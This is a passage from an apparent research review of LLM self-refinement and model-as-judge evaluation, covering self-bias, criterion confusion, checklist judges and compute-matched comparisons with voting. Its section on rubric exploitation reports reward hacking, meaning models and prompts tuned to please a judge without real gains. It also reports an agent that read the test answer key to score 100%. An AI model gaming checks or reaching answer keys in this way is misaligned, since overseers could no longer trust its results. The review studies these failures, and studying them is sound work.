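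In the main test, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model then listed the errors in its translation and revised it, for up to ten rounds. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major one 5, down to a minimum of −25. The program accepted a revision only if the model gave it a better score than the previous version. The researchers measured true quality mostly with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one.

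BLEURT detected no real improvement from GPT-4 or Gemini, although both models' own scores rose. A graduate student also scored samples of 50 Yoruba translations before and after revision. Measured against those scores, self-bias grew in all three models tested:

| Model | Self-bias, first translation | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

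In one example, a Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". The final version still had four rats developing diabetes, and the human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0.

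However, the translations of all three models did become more fluent and easier to understand with each round, according to UniEval, another automatic measure. A smoother sentence can make a mistranslation harder to notice, so better fluency may even contribute to self-bias.

On CommonGen-Hard, the word-list task described earlier, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate rose much faster, and the real gains then leveled off.

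#### Bias from choosing the best score

The rule for accepting revisions probably caused some of this growth in bias. Suppose a model's scores are noisy but correct on average. A program that keeps a revision only when its score is higher will tend to keep revisions the model happened to overrate, so the accepted versions will look better than they are even if the model has no general preference for its own work.

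In a further experiment by Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 when it scored a single translation of each sentence to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32 by its own scores. A program that returns the highest-scoring draft should therefore have that draft scored again, preferably by a different judge, before anyone reports the gain.

The models also seemed to favor their own style, so selection doesn't explain everything. When the three models tested paraphrased 100 translations by another system, bias rose in all three, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models scored them as improvements.

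Feedback from a program that had access to the human translation reduced the bias and improved the translations. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. With it, GPT-4 changed the rats to four-month-old mice that "were diabetic", and the human score improved from −11 to −1. As with the failed checklist items in RefineBench, the model could repair an error once something else had found it.

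### Can a judge tell criteria apart?

A claim that revision improved relevance, say, requires a relevance score that responds to relevance and little else. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by damaging texts in 18 specific ways and asking models to score them on 11 properties. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after three of these edits:

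| Edit | Should mainly lower | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | grammar | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Contradict the source | agreement with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Delete a sentence | informativeness | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Making a text contradict its source lowered its grammar score by 2.78 points, although the grammar was fine. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score. GPT-4 detected the damage better but also changed unrelated scores more. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, inconsistent improvements, and longer definitions didn't remove the confusion between criteria either.

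#### What confusion does to a measured gain

The effect on a refinement experiment can be written as

$$\Delta s_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\Delta q_k$$

where $\Delta q_k$ is the real change in property $k$ and $w_{jk}$ is how strongly the score for criterion $j$ responds to it. A perfect judge has a weight of 1 for the property it is scoring and 0 for all the others.

Suppose a judge's relevance score gives relevance a weight of 1 and fluency a weight of 0.3. If a revision makes the text 2 points more fluent and 0.5 points less relevant, the score rises by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The experiment would record a small gain in relevance even though relevance fell.

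When an evaluator confuses criteria, improving one quality can also raise the score for another that hasn't changed. If correcting spelling raises GPT-3.5's scores as much as adding mistakes lowered them, the coherence score would rise about a third as much as the grammar score. In an ablation, the instruction "check the spelling" would then appear to make texts more coherent.

#### Evidence from later judges

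Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare answers to difficult user questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the scores correlated above 0.93. The five scores also explained the overall verdict poorly for some models, leaving 26% of its variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for a DeepSeek model with its reasoning turned off.

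An answer that is better in one way is often better in others, so high correlations don't prove confusion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related criticism of Feuer and colleagues, that one of the statistics they used to compare judges partly reflects the answers being scored as well as the judge.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate real quality from halo, the tendency for one overall impression to influence every score. Sunkavalli estimated how strongly a judge's scores for different criteria remained correlated after accounting for essay quality. On one set of English essays, the median correlation across the model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays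 for models and people, had given the opposite result, so Sunkavalli considers the question open. But the study provides no good evidence that models are more prone to halo than people.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo effect from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 in the cheaper models tested.

A judge that separates the criteria may still misread one of them. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to score summaries on one criterion at a time. The models' internal activity contained different sets of features for different criteria, which suggests that they weren't applying a single notion of quality. Their scores agreed moderately well with experts' scores on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, however, agreement was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, where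 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

One possible reason is that all the summaries were in lowercase, and the fluency rubric asked for text with no formatting problems. The models may have counted missing capitals as a fault while the experts ignored them. If so, a revision that only added capitals would raise the fluency score without making the text more fluent by the experts' standard.

#### Do checklists help the judge?

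Replacing a broad criterion with yes-or-no questions leaves less room for interpretation. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested this with eight judges and six ways of generating checklists. They also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer were inconsistent.

When judges chose the better of two answers, selective checklist use significantly improved their agreement with human choices in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. When judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use brought no significant improvement in any combination. This suggests that, in an experiment with a checklist, comparing the draft and the revision side by side may work better than subtracting one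 score from the other.

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at checklist items that made a judge agree less with people. Over 85% of the ones they reviewed seemed reasonable, and many matched criteria that people had written. The judge may have misapplied these items, or the human raters may not have followed their own criteria consistently. In either case, a reasonable-looking checklist does not guarantee that a higher score reflects what people want.

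### Rubric exploitation in newer models

Much of the newer evidence comes from training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. Training optimizes for the judge's score far more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, so the effects won't be the same size in revision. A refinement prompt can still expose the same flaws in a rubric.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of a rubric's weight went to items that checked whether an answer mentioned something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. Its completeness score rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

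*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same pattern in medical advice. When a single judge marked the answers against two sets of criteria, the trained model gained on coverage but lost on the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. One answer first advised seeking emergency care 2,000 characters in, but it would still satisfy a checklist item such as "recommends emergency care".

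Exploitation doesn't require a change to the model's weights. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. A program automatically rewrote the system's prompt to raise the score a model judge gave its explanations. The judge favored certain keywords, and the new prompt made every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

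In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou measured the gap on grade-school math, where the correct answers are known. A small Qwen3 model generated answers without showing its reasoning, judged them itself, and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

A judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so it can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. With an accuracy of 20%, the gap could be as large as 80 points. When the model reasoned step by step on similar problems, it started with an accuracy of 83.6% and the gap was only 8.6 points. When a strong model revises answers to easy problems, a judge therefore can't overstate its accuracy by much, at least where an answer is simply right or wrong.

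### Checking whether a gain is real

#### A different judge

The essay experiment suggests scoring each version in a new conversation, which is an easy first step. Using a judge from another company's model family may also help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so their mistakes differ at least partly.

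Different judge models still share many mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, a Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterward, while a Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed after training.

A much better method was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. The method suits questions with a single answer that the judge can work out. It is harder to apply to an essay, since the judge's own essay wouldn't establish whether another one is good.

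The judge also has to stay the same before and after revision. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that a more detailed prompt made judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient when marking answers right or wrong, and that switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Updating a model can also change scores, as Sunkavalli found when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale than Sonnet 4.5 did.

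A small gain may be noise even with a fixed judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated that differences between systems had to exceed 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement reported in the studies it examined was 0.28 points.

#### Criteria the model hasn't seen

If a revision prompt and a judge use the same checklist, some of the gain in score may come from following the checklist's exact wording.Scoring the revision against additional, hidden criteria can reveal this, as the physicians' criteria did for medical advice. The hidden criteria have to cover properties that might suffer when the model pursues the visible ones, such as concision when the prompt asks for completeness.

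*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea to training by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, so the model never trains twice on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that this doesn't fix the faulty criteria. A refinement program could also randomly leave out some criteria each round, but if the user needs every requirement met, it would have to restore them all in the last round.

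*Rubric Dropout* also tracks the difference between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is always stricter, the difference stays constant. A difference that grows with each round suggests that the model is adapting to the training judge. The same comparison would work across the rounds of a refinement loop, but it can't detect mistakes that both judges share.

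#### Human ratings

Human raters can also be impressed by the wrong things. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. The crowd workers who rated the fluency of Haldar and colleagues' summaries disagreed with the experts about as strongly as Gemma did.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) built a program that used only the surface form of answers and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in one widely used dataset. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content. The voters themselves may not have been choosing by surface form, since better answers can also look different.

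That study proposes testing a judge with small edits, as Hu and colleagues did. A valid judge's score should change when an edit affects the property being judged and stay the same when it doesn't. A developer could run this test for each criterion before using a judge to measure revision. The test would also need examples that weren't used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 cases agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

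#### Measures without a judge

A program can check whether an answer matches exactly, a required word appears or a test passes without interpreting a criterion. Xu and colleagues used such a check to find that GPT-3.5 was overestimating its coverage, and Zhou used one to find that accuracy hadn't changed. These checks are the strongest evidence where they apply, but most cover only part of what people want. Counting required words doesn't show whether the text makes sense, and word overlap doesn't establish that it is grounded.

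Tests can also be exploited. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes some runs in which an agent found and read the answer key. Those runs scored 100%, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9% on the same six sets of tests. The tests graded the answers accurately, but the agent hadn't solved the problems. The answer key therefore has to be somewhere the revising model can't reach.

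## Does self-refinement reliably improve a model's outputs?

Many of the gains described so far came with help, such as a checklist, an outside score or a stronger critic. The usual claim for self-refinement needs none of these. It holds that a developer can ask a model to revise its own answer, tell it nothing about what is wrong, and expect a better answer back. The claim rests on five premises:

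1. The model can find the faults in its output.
2. It can repair the faults it finds.
3. It leaves the good parts alone.
4. The measured gain is a real change in the answer.
5. The gain exceeds what the same computation would buy otherwise.

If the first three are true, the revised answer is better. The fourth determines whether an experiment has shown this. If the fifth were false, outputs could still improve, but there would be little reason to use the method.

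The claim that self-refinement reliably improves a model's outputs does not hold in general. Its first three premises hold on some tasks but not others, and the fifth has the least support. Self-refinement works best when the prompt contains a standard that the model can check its output against step by step.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Early studies distinguished a model's ability to find errors from its ability to correct them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 lost accuracy on grade-school math and commonsense questions when they revised their answers without feedback. Tyen and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Chen and colleagues, found that models could correct a reasoning error if someone told them where it was. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that successful methods all had a reliable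 way to detect errors.

#### Revising without criteria

Lee and colleagues tested 34 newer models on RefineBench, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. In this part of the study, the models revised for up to five turns with no criteria. The change in the share of problems they passed ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points:

| Kind of model | Gained | Lost | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, instruction-tuned | 1 | 7 | −1.8 to +0.1 |
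| Proprietary, instruction-tuned | 1 | 4 | −1.6 to +0.1 |
| Open-weight, reasoning | 3 | 7 | −2.5 to +1.4 |
| Proprietary, reasoning | 9 | 2 | −0.8 to +2.6 |

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One percentage point is only ten problems, so many of these changes could be due to chance. The last row looks like a real but weak pattern. The largest gain took Gemini 2.5 Flash from 22.9% to 25.5%.

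Training for reasoning may help models refine their outputs. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 1.6 points and the "thinking" version gained 1.4, although the instruction-tuned version still finished with the higher score, 19.3% to 17.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it could think for longer, but this didn't make its revisions more effective, as its scores stayed nearly flat from turn to turn at every thinking length.

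Some gains in individual subjects were larger than the averages. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0. Law makes up 14% of the benchmark, so 7.8 points is about 11 problems. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, doing well in mathematics and statistics and poorly in law.

DeepSeek-R1 seems to have stopped looking for faults. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, and phrases that signal checking or correction became much rarer. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem at first, but by the third turn it only confirmed that its existing solution was consistent and concluded that no changes were needed.

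The main obstacle was probably finding faults, since two of these models improved greatly when shown the checklist. But the example checklist items showed that some of those "faults" were omissions only an examiner would have known about.

#### Revising answers that are easy to check

Self-refinement works much better when the task itself defines a correct answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, including SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find, but it is easy to check by substituting the values.

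The other tasks in the table are difficult reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The figures are the percentages of correct answers before and after one revision.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
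| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

On SAT, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. All ten gains in the first two rows are statistically significant, but only four of the ten results in the multiple-choice rows are.

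Stav and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate each BBEH subtask on how much reasoning it needs and how easily an answer can be checked. The average gain from revision correlated with both ease of checking (0.65) and need for reasoning (0.54). On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a movie, revision had no effect or made the answers slightly worse. The ratings are only two models' opinions, but they fit the contrast between SAT, where the formula in the prompt is a complete criterion, and RefineBench, where the examiners withheld their criteria.

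#### How the critique tells the model to check

Even when a task is checkable, the critique prompt must make the model do the checking. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested this with planning problems in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks, and each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

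Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, checked it, and wrote a new one if it judged the plan wrong, for up to ten rounds. A separate program determined whether the final plan worked. On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model made each check five times and followed the majority verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on this task.

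The researchers then made the critique prompt progressively vaguer, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

| What the critique prompt contained | First plan | Final plan | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules, and a three-step check for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| The three-step check without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
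| A general instruction to verify the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The three steps were to look up the action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Revision gained about 24 points with these steps and the rules, compared with about one point with the general instruction.

The last column suggests why. The loop ends when the model accepts a plan, so fewer calls mean it accepted plans sooner. With the vague prompt, it apparently accepted many bad plans. Whether a model can find faults in its own work therefore depends on what the prompt tells it to do, and the most useful criterion here was a procedure for the model to follow.

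These experiments also test the second premise on its own, because Bohnet and colleagues ran a version in which the checking program replaced the model's verdict. On Logistics, a set of delivery problems, this raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 95.0%, so the model's own checks worked nearly as well as the program's. On a harder set, accuracy was 18.9% without critique, 32.8% with self-critique and 38.8% with the checking program. Even when the program identified every wrong plan, the model usually failed to write a correct one in ten more attempts. When a task is near the limit of what the model can do, failed repairs therefore lower accuracy more than faulty checks do.

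### Leaving right answers alone

Stav and colleagues point out that revision made at most 2.1% of answers wrong on SAT and at most 13.25% on the other question sets. These are shares of all the answers, including those that were wrong to begin with. A model with few right answers can't lose many, however careless it is. The published counts imply these repair and damage rates:

| Task (repair rate / damage rate) | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
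|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 50% / 6% | 74% / 0% | 68% / <1% | 58% / <1% | 100% / 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 15% / 24% | 14% / 24% | 22% / 7% | 24% / 25% | 9% / <1% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12% / 35% | 20% / 38% | 11% / 8% | 27% / 23% | 25% / 3% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 10% / 63% | 12% / 77% | 17% / 63% | 19% / 52% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers, as a model should if it can verify that an answer works. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, but their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. Those four started with scores between 9.5% and 16.5%, which may be no better than guessing, so many of their right answers were probably lucky and revision may have amounted to guessing again.

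In tasks without a single right answer, a model may replace a good choice just because the prompt lets it. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, in which a one-word clue should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored higher with revision. Haiku didn't revise this heavily on other tasks, so the problem was specific to that combination of model and task. The researchers suggest treating a very high revision rate, which can be measured without an answer key, as a sign that the prompt needs work.

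Zhang tested a larger group of 29 open-weight models in a study of confidence gates and found that always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, 10 of 28 on grade-school math and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

A model that repairs more of its wrong answers than another can still lose accuracy overall. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers but damaged 5.4% of its right ones, for a net loss of 1.1 points. OLMo 3.1 32B repaired 20.7% and damaged 1.4%, for a net gain of 1.7 points. This pattern follows from the identity linking repair, damage and accuracy when most of a model's initial answers are right.

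Further rounds may do more damage than the first. When Lee and colleagues traced DeepSeek-R1's answers, only 2.6% of the results went from correct to incorrect at the first revision. At the second, 19.1% did, while 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. It isn't clear what these percentages count, because only about 8% of R1's answers passed, far fewer than the share marked correct here, and the pass rate barely changed between those turns. They may refer to individual checklist items, perhaps only in the answers R1 was still revising.

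The planning loop was less likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because it asked for a new plan only after the model had rejected the old one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro very rarely rejected a correct plan. Its usual mistake was to accept a bad plan, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Altered answers and newly readable ones

A program that scores thousands of responses has to extract the final answer from each one. If the model runs out of space before it reaches a conclusion, or writes the answer in an unexpected format, the program marks the response wrong. Revision gives the model another chance to finish or to use the expected format, so the score can rise even if the model doesn't change its answer.

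Chen and colleagues separated the two effects. They sorted each pair of first and revised answers by whether the program could read both, only one, or neither. The total change in accuracy is then exactly

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{altered}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$ is the share of pairs that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only pairs in which both answers are readable. The second term is the share in which only the revised answer is readable and it is right. The third is the share in which only the first answer is readable and it is right.

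They ran up to two rounds of revision on small and medium-sized models, mostly Qwen3.5 with its thinking mode off. These six results, in percentage points, show the range:

| Model and test | Total change | From altered answers | From newly readable answers | From answers no longer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, competition math | +10.3 | 0 | +10.2 | 0 |
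| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, trivia | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, science questions | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The two largest gains came almost entirely from readability. Trivia was an exception, since the 4B model corrected some of its answers. The 2B model's MMLU score rose by eight points even though the answers it changed were worse on balance.

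The same effect can make self-refinement appear to lower scores. In an early version of the experiment, the prompts often left the model too little room to finish its revision, and Qwen3.5 4B seemed to lose 6.8 points on grade-school math. With better prompts, it gained 1.0 point. Almost all of the difference came from whether its answers were readable.

#### How firm the split is

An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so the split alone doesn't prove that the model had the same answer all along. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the reasoning the models had written and forcing them to end it with a valid answer, such as an option letter, which made every answer readable.

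If readability explained the whole difference between the total change and the change from altered answers, forcing an answer should have removed that difference. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, forcing an answer removed 55% to 85% of it, with a median of 71%. For Qwen3.5 9B on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The rest could come from real corrections, or the forced ending could have prompted the model to settle on an answer it hadn't reached before.

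Adding a conclusion to an unfinished answer improves it from a user's point of view, but there are simpler ways to do this than a critique. In one exploratory test on grade-school math, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first answers of Qwen3.5 4B recovered the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the full revision procedure. This was an extreme case. Revision recovered more right answers than the shortcut in five of the eight combinations with usable results, though in three of those five the shortcut recovered at least 80% as many.

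The researchers also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Total gains ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the net gain from altered answers was zero in all five tests. However, both answers were readable for only 51% to 74% of the questions, so much of the data can't show whether the models could correct themselves. The cautious revision prompt may also have discouraged real corrections.

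#### Other results that need the same check

The biggest gain on math in Zhang's study may have a similar explanation. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on grade-school problems, though it also made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment on confidence, the older Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on the same test before any revision. This suggests that something other than ability lowered Llama 3.1 8B's first score, such as a short length limit or a request to answer without showing its work.

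Zhang examined two other runs and found that their results also depended on the procedure. OLMo 3 7B got 533 problems right both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On 432 of the 1,319 problems, the model gave no clear verdict, so the program kept the first answer by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but about half of its first attempts had hit the reasoning limit before they were complete. Both results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models can revise.

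### What the same computation would buy

Self-refinement makes a model write several times as much text, so a fair test compares it with other ways of generating that much text. Mirzaei compared seven methods with the vote over repeated solutions described earlier, using equal numbers of tokens, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

None of the methods reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. All 18 comparisons that involved a model judging or rewriting its own work came out negative, though not all of them significantly. The results for Self-Refine are especially stark:

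| Model and test | One solution | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, grade-school math | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition math | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, grade-school math | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition math | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, grade-school math | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition math | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

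In five of the six rows, the model wrote about five or six times as much text over three rounds of critique and rewriting as it did for a single solution, with exactly the same accuracy. This comparison favors Self-Refine because it counts only the text the model writes, not the drafts and critiques it has to reread.

Larger models may do better, but the evidence from this size range is mixed. Asking the model to pick the best of its eight solutions scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower than voting at 1.5B, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points lower at 7B. Rewriting's disadvantage didn't shrink in the same way.

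#### Combining revision with voting

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from combining refinement with voting. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, put each one through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then voted. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of competition problems, this beat voting over eight unrevised solutions in 18 of the 20 comparisons.

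However, voting alone and voting with revision used the same number of solutions, not the same amount of computation. Generating eight solutions takes eight model calls, and revising them over four rounds, with three calls per solution in each round, adds 96 more. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give voting equal computation. Their study therefore shows that revision adds something to a vote, but not that it adds more than extra votes would.

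The largest gain Bilal and colleagues reported started from a suspiciously low score. Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. In Mirzaei's study, the instruction-tuned version of that model reached the same 58.0% on a sample of those problems by voting over eight unrevised solutions. When Bilal and colleagues left out the critique, their procedure still reached 55.6%, so the critique contributed little of the improvement.

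*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) tested a method that divides its computation between revising solutions and starting new ones. When the method and voting used the same number of arithmetic operations, the method tied with voting on three of five sets of math problems and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the other two.

The method can still be the better choice when speed matters. It reuses text from earlier solutions and checks it in parallel, so it needed only 41% to 61% as many sequential steps as voting. But that advantage depends on total computation being fixed. When sequential steps were limited instead, voting reached the same accuracy on MATH500 with less than half the computation.

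The strongest result for revision comes from *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On most tests, it matched or beat voting over 20 solutions while using between a twelfth and a half of the tokens. On one set of hard competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 11.7 points higher than with voting, using almost the same number of tokens.

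That last comparison is fair, and it goes against the general pattern. The others are less clear, because voting often levels off early. On another set, for example, *CoRefine* scored 90.0% with a fifth of the tokens that 20 votes used to score 90.6%. Four votes would also use about a fifth of the tokens, and might score nearly as well. Stopping early seems to be part of the advantage, which fits the evidence that unneeded revisions waste tokens at best.

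#### Tasks without a vote

Voting needs answers that a program can match, and plans and essays rarely agree word for word. For planning, researchers could instead compare self-refinement with having the model write several fresh plans and return the first one that passes its own check. Bohnet and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison. Their loop kept the failed plans and critiques in the prompt, and a version without that history would show whether the model learned from its critiques or only benefited from making more attempts and checking them well.

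In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers over ten rounds each. The prompt listed clarity, coherence, conciseness and scientific writing quality as criteria, and included an instruction to preserve all the technical content.

The changes quickly died out. With randomness turned off, the first revision altered about 6% of the text on average and the tenth only 0.03%. All the abstracts reached a point where the model returned the text unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions. At the default setting, the average size of the edits closely followed

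$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the share of the text that changes in round $t$, counting from zero. Apart from the constant, each round therefore changed about 40% as much as the one before. The constant means that the model kept making small changes, such as altering punctuation, to about 0.7% of the text. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when two rounds in a row change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of its length.

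A text that stops changing isn't necessarily good. It may only have reached the style the model prefers. To test quality, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts:

| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| After one revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| After ten revisions | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

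Gemini preferred the last version of all ten abstracts and found no loss of technical accuracy in any of them. This is some evidence that a recent model can improve its writing when the prompt names the qualities it should aim for. But conciseness scores rose more after the first round than during it, even though most of the editing happened in that round. Perfect average scores after such small edits suggest that Gemini was responding to polish, and a judge's scores can rise without any real improvement. No human readers, including the papers' authors, rated the results. People also wrote the original abstracts, so the first round wasn't self-refinement.

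### Models trained to check and revise

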